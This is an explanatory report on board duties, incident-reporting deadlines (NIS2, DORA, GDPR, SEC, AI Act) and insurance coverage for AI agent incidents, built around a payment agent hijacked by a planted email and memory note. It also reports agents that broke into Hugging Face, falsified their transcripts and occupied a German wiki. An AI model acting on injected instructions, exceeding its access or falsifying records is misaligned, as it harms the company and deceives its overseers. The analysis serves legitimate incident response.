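On 13 August 2026, the same court dismissed a later case about a door plug that blew out of a Boeing plane in flight. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), shareholders said the directors and officers had failed to act on "dozens of alleged red flags". The court found that the board had robust reporting mechanisms and had exercised business judgement. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage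 to the company, that directors must have consciously ignored it, and that it must be closely related to the harm that followed.

Skadden and Debevoise are law firms that advise companies, so they would naturally welcome this decision. Courts have let other claims proceed. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes a September 2025 ruling that let a case against a drug maker's former leaders continue. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports a ruling that directors and senior officers may be liable if they fail to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct. The courts made all these rulings before trial, assuming the allegations were true, so they didn't find anyone liable.

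Cases about computer security are the closest precedents for agents. Delaware courts dismissed oversight claims after large breaches at the hotel company Marriott and the software company SolarWinds. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, says the court in the SolarWinds case accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide online services. The Center thinks some uses of AI could meet the same standard. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* notes that no final Delaware decision has applied *Caremark* specifically to AI.

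Suppose internal auditors warned the board in March that one agent could change bank details and make payments to those accounts. If the directors asked for a fix, set a deadline and followed it up, a court would be unlikely to hold them liable, even if the fix came too late. If they heard the same warning three times and never discussed it, shareholders would have a much better case, especially at a company whose main business is payments. Directors therefore need minutes that show what they asked and what management did about it. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance likewise recommends clear committee duties and records made at the time. Wachtell Lipton (2026) notes that courts have extended directors' duty of oversight to company officers, so the head of security may also have a duty to report a serious warning upwards.

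### Directors' duties under NIS2

The European Union's NIS2 directive, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), sets cybersecurity rules for "essential" and "important" organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires member states to ensure that these organisations' management bodies approve the cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the directive's rules on them. The measures include incident handling and business continuity. Members of the management bodies must also take training.

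Article 20 doesn't require proof of bad faith, so it may expose directors to liability in cases where a Delaware claim would fail. But each member state puts the directive into its own law, and DLA Piper (2025) warns that working out which state's rules apply can be complex for a multinational group. Guidance for boards from NCSC Ireland, the national cybersecurity agency, places accountability at the highest executive level. A management body can let the head of security run the measures, but it remains accountable for overseeing them.

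Neither Delaware law nor Article 20 of NIS2 requires directors to approve an emergency stop. The company's security measures can include the rule that lets a clerk hold payments, and directors can approve it months before anyone uses it. That approval would help the company meet its NIS2 duties, and in Delaware the minutes would be evidence that directors had considered the risk.

### When the board should commission an independent review

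Management can review its own response to most AI agent incidents. The board should consider an independent review if a senior executive approved the agent against advice, if managers ignored earlier warnings, or if the harm reached people outside the company. It should also consider one if a large loss remains unexplained, or if the evidence contradicts what management has told the directors.

A committee of directors who had no part in approving the agent should choose the reviewers and receive their report directly. The reviewers shouldn't have sold, installed or tested the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA list partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators among their preparation measures. A company that waits until after an incident may lose days negotiating a contract, so it should at least choose a firm beforehand. Responders still need to copy the evidence in the first hour, before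 any reviewer arrives.

The review should cover management's decisions as well as the agent's behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of events. But the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered only the agents. It didn't cover how OpenAI's staff had handled the early warnings, which a board would most need an outsider to check.

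An independent review can conflict with the team's own review. The Coalition for Secure AI tells teams to look for ways to improve the system rather than people to blame, which will probably make staff speak more openly. But a board may have to ask which executive cancelled the phone checks on new bank details. It's better to hold separate reviews and to tell staff, before they speak, how the company may use their answers.

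### Who benefits from each explanation

Bruder and colleagues point out that how a company labels an incident can affect who responds, which legal duties apply and whether anyone broke a policy. People therefore have reasons to prefer one label before they know the facts.

An agent owner may prefer to call the incident an attack, because it is easier to say that criminals deceived the agent than to admit giving it too much access. The executives who approved the agent have the same interest, and may also want to protect a project they have praised to the board. Security may prefer to call it a malfunction, because a successful attack suggests that its defences failed. It can also cite Porter's forecast that internal policy violations will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. Even if the forecast is right, it is weak evidence about what caused 24 payments to new bank accounts.

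Others have interests too. The employee who uploaded the spreadsheet at 11:40 may delete it for fear of dismissal. In Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model. The cause of the incident may also affect an insurance claim. Bruder and colleagues warn that pressure to innovate quickly can conflict with the priorities of incident response, so an agent owner with a savings target may push for an early restart without meaning to hide anything.

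A small bias can change who leads the investigation. In the payment example, the suspicious email raised the team's estimate from 20% to 67%, well past the one-third threshold for security to lead. If a defensive head of security had insisted on starting at 5%, the estimate would have risen to only 30% and operations would have kept the lead. A list of signs that automatically transfer the lead avoids this problem, because an outside email requesting the change would put security in charge whatever the starting estimate.

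The company can reduce these conflicts in several other ways:

- At the first checkpoint, everyone with authority over the response says whether they approved, built or sold the agent, or depend on it for a bonus.
- The incident commander comes from outside the agent owner's department.
- Somebody with no stake in the cause agrees before the team closes the search for an attacker.
- The agent owner can't edit or delete the agent's logs.
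- Managers postpone decisions about discipline until the cause is clear, so staff have less reason to hide mistakes.

These measures reduce bias but can't remove it, especially in a small company, where almost everyone may have supported the agent. The Japan AI Safety Institute says an organisation should be able to explain afterwards why it responded to an AI incident as it did. If the commander records the evidence for each major decision when making it, an outsider can later check whether the preferred explanation was also the best supported.

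### Does involving five functions slow the response?

Requiring all five functions to agree before anyone stopped the agent would slow the response badly. Suppose the company has an independent 80% chance of reaching each function's representative within ten minutes. The chance of reaching all five in that time is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other two thirds of cases, the company would lose at least another $80,000 before it reached them all.

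Under the decision map, the person on duty places the first hold without waiting for anyone else to agree. That person then makes one call, and the incident commander brings in the others. Finance can call the banks while security copies the agent's memory and legal stops the deletion of records. Involving more functions can make this stage faster, because a security analyst trying to recall the payments would first have to find out whom to call at the bank.

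The objection is stronger for later decisions. Consulting several people before a restart takes longer than letting the agent owner decide, and every extra hour offline costs the company money. Each additional person also makes news of the investigation more likely to leak to an insider or the press. A company should therefore involve all five functions only in serious incidents. If an agent mislabels a support ticket, only the agent owner and perhaps one security analyst need to be involved.

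In a company of 20 people, one person may be the agent owner, the finance director and the incident commander. Such a company can't realistically have five separate roles, but it can still ask an outside accountant or security firm to check the suspected cause before restarting the agent.

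## What must be reported while the cause is unknown?

A company may have to report an AI agent incident before it knows the cause. Most of the main US and EU rules cover accidents as well as attacks, so the duty to report usually depends on how much harm the agent did. Malice matters under a few rules, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires a company to indicate within 24 hours whether it suspects a malicious act. The company can list the cause as unknown in an early report, as long as it updates the report later.

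Commentators on the Hugging Face break-in disagreed about how much a victim's legal duties depend on who the attacker is. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* argues that the timing and thresholds for notification depend, directly or indirectly, on how the actor and the event are classified. The law firm HSF Kramer argues in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that most rules apply to victims exactly as before, even when the attacker isn't human. The legal texts mostly support HSF Kramer, though some EU rules are exceptions.

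The rules differ more in when the reporting period starts. Under GDPR and NIS2, it starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, but under the US rules for listed companies and banks, it starts when the company decides the incident is serious enough to report. If the clerk in the payment example raises the alarm at 14:00 on a Monday, a cautious company would treat its NIS2 warning as due by 14:00 on Tuesday and its GDPR notification by 14:00 on Thursday. The US reporting periods might not have started by then.

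### US securities disclosure

A company listed in the United States must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, within four business days of determining that the incident is material. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.

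The cybersecurity rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or their data. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that an accident can be an unauthorised occurrence even if nobody has confirmed malicious activity, and gave the example of a company that accidentally exposes customer data.

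On that reading, the noon payments probably qualify whatever the cause, because the false bank details damaged the integrity of the supplier records. The hardest case is if the faulty spreadsheet was the cause, since an employee told the agent to apply it. But nobody authorised the wrong account numbers, so the company would be taking a risk if it skipped the materiality analysis because of the employee's instruction.

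An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A loss of $960,000 is 19% of annual profit for a company that earns $5 million, and trivial for one that earns $5 billion. Lost customers and damage to the company's reputation also matter when judging materiality.

The company must assess materiality without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so it can't wait for the investigation to finish. The SEC's example of unreasonable delay is a board committee deliberately postponing its meeting past the time it normally needs to convene. If the company decides on Wednesday that the incident is material, it has to file by the following Tuesday.

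A company that hasn't yet decided whether an incident is material can disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K. If it later decides the incident is material, it has four business days from that decision to file under Item 1.05, as Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity* explains. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

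The rule may not last. In April 2026, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). Companies were still filing under it that summer.

### The 36-hour rule for US banks

US banking organisations must tell their federal regulator about a serious computer incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. The requirement applies when an incident has actually harmed a system or its information and has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's operations. Such a disruption might stop a large share of customers from using their accounts, or shut down a business line whose failure would cost the bank material revenue.

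The rule applies whether or not an incident was malicious. When the three federal banking agencies issued it in 2021, they said that such incidents can come from hardware or software failures and staff errors as well as from attacks. Their examples include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages. The rule doesn't require an analysis of the cause, so a bank can meet it with a short email or phone call.

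Even if the company were a bank, it might not have to report the payment incident, because $960,000 in misdirected supplier payments wouldn't necessarily disrupt banking. But if the bank stopped every agent that shared the suspect key and customers could no longer make transfers, the containment itself could make the incident reportable under the rule.

### GDPR

The EU's data protection law, GDPR, defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. The company responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. HSF Kramer points out that the 72 hours start when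 the company becomes aware of the breach, not when the investigation ends, and that the company can supply the details in phases.

European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. In the payment example, the records contain personal data if a supplier is a sole trader, but a large corporation's account number usually isn't personal data.

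The cause can still affect the decision indirectly. If an employee misaligned the rows in a spreadsheet, the harm may be limited to the wrong payments, but an attacker who controlled the agent might also have copied everything it could read in the finance mailbox. A company that assumes a spreadsheet error could therefore underestimate the risk to people and wrongly decide not to notify.

The European Commission proposed looser rules in November 2025. Its "digital omnibus", a law that would amend several digital rules at once, would extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require notifying the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed only on a negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) notes that no obligation has changed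 yet, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

### NIS2 and the question about malice

Organisations covered by NIS2 must report any incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to their services, serious financial loss to themselves or considerable damage to others. This includes accidents, because NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises data or services.

A company makes at least three reports under Article 23:

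- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident, it sends an early warning. Where applicable, this must indicate whether the company suspects that "unlawful or malicious acts" caused the incident.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a notification that updates the warning and gives a first assessment of severity and impact.
- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report with the type of threat or root cause that *likely* triggered the incident. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead.

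The early warning therefore requires a company to state whether it suspects malice before most investigations end. The directive sets no threshold for how likely malice must be to count as suspected, but a company can set its own beforehand. Any one of the signs that put security in the lead, such as an outside message that requested the harmful change, would be a good reason to answer yes.

In the payment example, the company has no such sign at 14:30, only a suspicious spreadsheet. If it answered no, it would have to change its answer at 16:00, when security finds the email. It would do better to answer that it hasn't ruled out a malicious act. If the form offers only yes or no, the company can wait, since the deadline is Tuesday afternoon and it would have strong evidence of an attack by 18:30 on Monday. If it reached the deadline with only an untested theory, answering yes and explaining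 the uncertainty would be safer than answering no.

Answering yes also helps the company, because the national response team must then advise it on how to report a suspected crime. Under Article 23, notifying does not by itself increase the company's liability.

Suspected malice can also affect whether cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses must report an incident. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident is significant for them, and therefore reportable, if the direct loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Successful, unauthorised and "suspectedly malicious" access can be significant even without a loss that large, if it could severely disrupt operations.

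### DORA

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's reporting rules. DORA covers unplanned events that compromise the security of systems and harm data or services, whether or not anyone caused them deliberately. A firm must report any incident it classifies as major.

The first notification is due within four hours of that classification and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, even if nothing has changed. The final report, which gives the root cause, is due within a month of the intermediate report.

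Malice matters more for this classification than for any of the other deadlines. If an incident affects critical services, successful malicious access that may lead to data losses makes it major. Without malicious access, the incident must meet at least two other thresholds, such as a loss above €100,000 and an effect in two or more member states.

Suppose a bank's payment agent misdirects $960,000, all within one country, and the bank finds that the incident passes only the loss threshold. The incident is major if an attacker got into the bank's systems through the agent and could have taken data, but not if a faulty file was the cause. The bank should repeat the classification at each checkpoint, because even one suspicious email could point to an attack that makes the incident major and leaves the bank four hours to report it.

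### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. One, in Article 73, covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. They must report a "serious incident" whether or not anyone acted maliciously. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunctioning that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

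The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the company using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is another reason to keep the original agent suspended and restore service with a clean one.

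A second omnibus, which covers only AI, became law in July 2026 and changed these dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, so Article 73 seems to have little practical effect before then. An accounts-payable agent probably won't be high-risk even after those dates. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, incidents involving AI used by financial firms need an AI Act report in addition to the DORA one only if they involve fundamental rights.

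The other duty, in Article 55, already applies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act gives no number of days, but under the voluntary Code of Practice the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

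Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in fell under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which fits that exemption better than the already public GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway.

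OpenAI also filed a report after its agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running, Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. He notes that under the Code, reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier for a provider to report a doubtful case.

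### Developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they don't cover a company whose accounts-payable agent misdirects money, though they might have covered OpenAI. Under California's law, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

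Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions.

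Wijk and colleagues later found that some of the agents had falsified their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. It is still hard to argue that the break-in showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena also object to the test's design, because a developer may need an investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

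### The US rule that isn't in force yet

Once CISA's final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). It was still under review on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

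The rule's final wording will matter for agents because the Act builds on a definition of incidents that jeopardise systems "without lawful authority", and it isn't obvious whether that covers an agent misusing its valid permissions. Until the rule takes effect, companies can report to CISA voluntarily. The US practices of October 2026 also encourage them to do so for control incidents.

### Writing an early report

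An early report should keep what the company has confirmed apart from what it suspects and what it doesn't know. At 14:30, the company in the payment example could write:

> Between 12:00 and 14:00 today, our accounts-payable agent made 24 payments, totalling $960,000, to bank accounts it had just entered in our supplier records. At 14:00 we blocked further payments to recently changed accounts. We do not yet know the cause. An employee uploaded a supplier file at 11:40, and we are testing it for errors. We are also checking for outside interference and have not ruled out a malicious act. We will send an update by 20:00.

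Every sentence in this report would still be true after the company found the attacker's email. Calling the incident a "malfunction" or an "attack" would have presented a guess as a finding.

Saying "We have found no evidence of an attack" is risky in the first hours, because readers may assume the search was thorough. It is more accurate to say what the search covered: "All 24 payment orders match the agent's own records. We have not yet examined its memory." The company should avoid calling an incident "contained" when it has blocked the payments but hasn't checked the agent's other keys. The team's probability estimates belong in the internal log, since they rest partly on judgement and an outsider could mistake them for measurements.

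Hugging Face's first public statement shows why it matters to separate findings from possibilities. The company stated as fact that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion, which proved correct. Its suggestions about the kind of model involved were wrong, but it had presented them only as possibilities, so it didn't have to withdraw a finding when OpenAI came forward.

Companies that report to several authorities should write one statement of facts and adapt it to each form. If the public filing mentions a "system error" while the NIS2 warning mentions a suspected crime, someone will eventually notice the difference. The statement should be ready before the first deadline so that the company's chief lawyer can approve the notices to authorities quickly.

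### Correcting the report

A correction should say what has changed and which earlier statement it replaces. By 18:30, the company could send this:

> We now suspect a malicious act. Before the agent changed the bank details, it read an email from a supposed billing service asking for the changes. Nine suppliers have told us they do not know this service. We do not know who sent the email. This replaces our earlier statement that we did not know the cause.

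Everyone who received the first version should receive the second, so the company needs a list of who received which version and when. It should also keep the first version, because an investigator may ask what the company knew at the time.

NIS2, DORA and GDPR all let organisations add information later. In a US securities filing, the company must say which required details are missing and amend the form within four business days of learning them, as The Art of Service's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* summarises. River Financial filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and made three amendments over the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings. A company may also have a duty to correct a filing that was untrue when submitted, even if the filing left nothing out.

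### The risk of each label

If a company reports an incident as a malfunction before it knows the cause, the authorities have less reason to warn others who may have received the same email. Its own staff may also stop looking for an attacker, as happened at the plant hit by Triton. If an attack comes to light later, the first report can look like an attempt to hide it.

The SEC has punished companies for playing down intrusions. In October 2024, it charged Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast with misleading investors about breaches linked to the SolarWinds attack. Unisys paid $4 million and the others about $1 million each, without admitting the findings. According to the SEC, these companies already knew about the intrusions, so the cases don't show that the agency would punish an honest early mistake about the cause.

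A company that announces an attack without evidence can harm others and itself. Suppose a genuine supplier sent the email and mistyped an account number. If the company publicly called it fraud, the supplier could lose customers and might sue. Business partners might needlessly cut their connections to the company. If the cause turned out to be the company's own spreadsheet, investors could accuse it of inventing an attack to excuse weak controls.

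These risks depend on who reads the report. A company can tell an authority in confidence that it suspects a malicious act without accusing anyone by name, and it can withdraw the suspicion in its next update. A public filing can move the share price within minutes. Companies should therefore quickly report a suspicion to the authorities but be slower to publish it, as long as the public version doesn't suggest that they have ruled out a malicious act.

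### The regimes by deadline

A company may also owe notice under its contracts, US state laws on personal data, or the rules of its own industry. These are the main regimes as of December 2026:

| Regime | First deadline | What starts the clock | What triggers the duty | Does malice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU financial firms) | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after awareness | Classifying the incident as major | A major incident affecting systems, data or services | Yes, malicious access can make an incident major |
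| NIS2 (EU essential and important organisations) | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others | Usually not for the duty, but the company must indicate any suspicion |
| US bank rule | 36 hours | Determining that a reportable incident has occurred | Actual harm to systems or data, with material disruption occurring or likely | No |
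| GDPR | 72 hours | Awareness of the breach | A personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | No, but it can change the assessment of risk |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | 72 hours, not yet in force | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | A substantial cyber incident | Depends on the final rule |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Learning of the incident | A critical safety incident at a frontier developer | No attacker needed, but deception by the model can count |
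| SEC Item 1.05 (US-listed companies) | 4 business days | Determining that the incident is material | A material cybersecurity incident | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 (most capable models) | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement | A serious incident | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 to 15 days, in practice from December 2027 | Awareness, or earlier if a causal link is likely | A serious incident | No |
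| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Discovery of the incident | A critical safety incident at a frontier developer | No attacker needed, but deception by the model can count |

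## Who bears the loss if it was an attack, and who if it was not?

The company bears the loss first, whatever the cause, because it normally still owes its suppliers the misdirected money. Its insurers are more likely to pay if an attacker hijacked the agent than if the agent or an employee made a mistake. But insurers often set low limits on cover for payments made through deception, and money sent by mistake is often easier to recover from the recipient.

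In the payment example, $960,000 left the company and the banks froze $520,000 of it. If the banks return all of that, $440,000 is still missing. No court appears to have decided an insurance claim over an AI agent that paid the wrong account. The nearest precedents are US cases in which fraudsters tricked employees into paying, and the outcome of each depended on the wording of the policy and on state law.

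### Which policies may respond

Crime policies cover money lost through theft and certain kinds of fraud. Cyber policies mainly cover the costs of a security failure, such as investigation and lost income, though some also cover fraudulent transfers. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers claims by clients who say the company's work harmed them. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against the company's leaders. The insurer Chubb warns in a guide for risk managers that one AI incident may trigger several policies at once.

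| Policy | An attacker steered the agent | The agent acted unasked | People gave it a faulty file or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Possibly the missing money, often up to a low limit | Probably nothing, because nobody committed fraud | Probably nothing |
| Cyber | Investigation and lost income, and the missing money if the policy includes transfer fraud | Disputed, because nobody broke in | Probably not the missing money, though some policies cover lost income after an accidental failure |
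| Professional liability | A client's claim, if the agent was paying the client's bills | The same | The same |
| D&O | Claims that directors ignored warnings | The same | The same |

Whether professional liability or directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays depends more on who is suing than on what went wrong. Neither reimburses a company that has lost only its own money.

### Computer fraud and unauthorised access

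Many crime policies cover "computer fraud", but courts disagree about whether the term requires a break-in. In 2015, New York's highest court considered the case of a health insurer that had lost $18 million to false medical claims. New York Appellate Digest's *Unambiguous Language in Rider Covered Loss Caused by Hackers Gaining Unauthorized Access* quotes the ruling that the policy covered unauthorised access to the computers, not "fraudulent content" submitted by authorised users.

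The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same New York law more generously in 2018 in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company*. Fraudsters had used code that made their emails appear to come from a senior person at the company. Although nobody had hacked in, the court found computer fraud because the code had entered the email system and changed what it displayed, and it upheld an award of $5.8 million. Other courts are stricter. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes a company that paid fake supplier invoices and lost its computer fraud claim, even though the thief had also hacked the purchasing manager's email account.

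A thief who uses the agent's stolen key clearly has unauthorised access. The email from the supposed billing service is harder to classify. Anyone can write to a finance mailbox, so the insurer could argue that false content arrived through an open channel, as in the 2015 case. The company could reply that the email took control of a program with payment rights, which interferes with the computer system itself. The cyber insurer Coalition supports the company's view on its website, which treats a prompt injection that exposes hospital records as a security failure. But that example involves data rather than money, and it doesn't bind other insurers.

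### Direct loss

Policies usually require the loss to result "directly" from the fraud. Insurers have argued that a loss isn't direct if an employee chose to make the payment. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in Medidata's case because the employees believed they were following a senior colleague's orders. Covington's *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018) reports that another appeals court rejected an insurer's "direct loss" defence the same month. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit’s Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022) reports that, in a later case about a fake invoice, the Ninth Circuit held that the loss still resulted directly from the fraud even though an employee had paid the invoice.

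With an agent, there may be no employee between the fraud and the payment, which should help the company's insurance claim. But in the closest case about a tricked machine, the Eleventh Circuit's *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Company* (2018), the company couldn't recover its $10.7 million. Callers had exploited a flaw in an automated phone system to redeem the same prepaid credit more than once. King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Delivers Partial Victory for Policyholders* explains that the court accepted that manipulating the phone system counted as using a computer. However, the court found that the loss did not result directly from the fraud. Buechner (2018), a lawyer, quotes its test, under which a direct result follows "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption".

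The noon payments began ten minutes after the agent read the email, and each sent money straight out of the company. The loss was far more immediate than in the phone case, where it came later and after several steps. However, the attacker had also planted a note in the agent's memory eight days earlier, and a strict court might see that delay as an interruption. The result is hard to predict even within one court. *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Crime Policy Covers Email Phishing Scheme* (Simpson Thacher, 2019) describes a case in which the Eleventh Circuit, again applying Georgia law, found that a phishing loss *was* direct.

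### Voluntary transfers and low limits

Some property policies exclude money that the policyholder "voluntarily" gives away, even when tricked into it. American Legal Blogger's *South Carolina Court Of Appeals Rules Endorsement Covering Theft Did Not Cover* reports on a bookkeeper who wired money to a hacker. The court held that the transfer was voluntary because the bookkeeper meant to send the money, though not to a hacker.

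It's uncertain whether an agent can do anything "voluntarily" in this sense. The company could argue that no person decided to pay the thief. The insurer could answer that the company authorised the agent to make payments and must accept them as its own. According to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers*, major merchants already take a similar position, having changed their terms so that an authorised agent's purchase counts as the customer's.

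Insurers often provide separate cover for payments a policyholder was tricked into making, under names such as "social engineering" or "deception fraud", with a much lower limit. The facts in the Fifth Circuit's *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026) are very close to the payment example. A recreational vehicle dealer received an email in its builder's name with new bank details, updated its records and paid an invoice of $1,251,068. Its policy covered computer and funds transfer fraud up to $2 million but deception fraud only up to $100,000, and the deception clause excluded such losses from the rest of the policy. The insurer paid $100,000, leaving the dealer with 92% of the loss, and in June the court agreed that the insurer owed nothing more.

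That policy defined deception fraud as intentionally misleading "a person". If an agent isn't a person and no employee was misled, neither the $100,000 limit nor the exclusion would apply, and the company could claim under the larger computer fraud cover if it met that cover's terms. The policyholder had to pay the first $50,000 under that cover, so the insurer would pay $390,000 of the missing $440,000 instead of $100,000. By the same reasoning, a company whose policy covered only deception fraud could get nothing.

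Coverage can also depend on whom the impostor pretended to be. Simpson Thacher's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy for Law Firm Defrauded by Imposter* (2026) describes a policy that required the impostor to pose as someone with whom the firm already had a contract. The firm lost because the person being impersonated had never been a client. The supposed billing service in the payment example had no contract with the company either, although it claimed to act for suppliers that did.

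The company also should not expect a separate insurance limit for each of its 24 payments. National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026) reports on a builder that made several payments in one scam and could claim only one limit. An agent that repeats a mistake every five minutes can quickly use up a single limit.

### When there was no attacker

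If the agent took bank details from an old file without being asked, the company has no fraud to claim for, and it may have no security failure either. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), the chief executive of Armilla AI says the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". Armilla sells AI insurance, so it gains if companies worry about this gap. But if an agent worked as designed and made a costly decision, some cyber insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event. QBE says its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident that AI sets off, but it isn't clear that a mistaken payment would count as one.

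The PocketOS deletion raises the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are written for intrusions, but the PocketOS agent used a valid key.

Some newer policies explicitly cover AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that covers up to $50 million and is tied to an audit of the agent. Because it is a liability policy, it may pay a customer whom the agent harms without refunding the company's own misdirected money. Munich Re's aiSure backs performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. If the vendor of the accounts-payable agent had given one, the company might have a claim under it.

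The faulty spreadsheet would be the weakest insurance claim, because it is an ordinary business error. A case with no established cause isn't much stronger. Under the Texas law that the Fifth Circuit applied, the policyholder has to show that the policy covers the loss before the insurer has to prove an exclusion. A company that closes its investigation with "cause undetermined" may be unable to show fraud.

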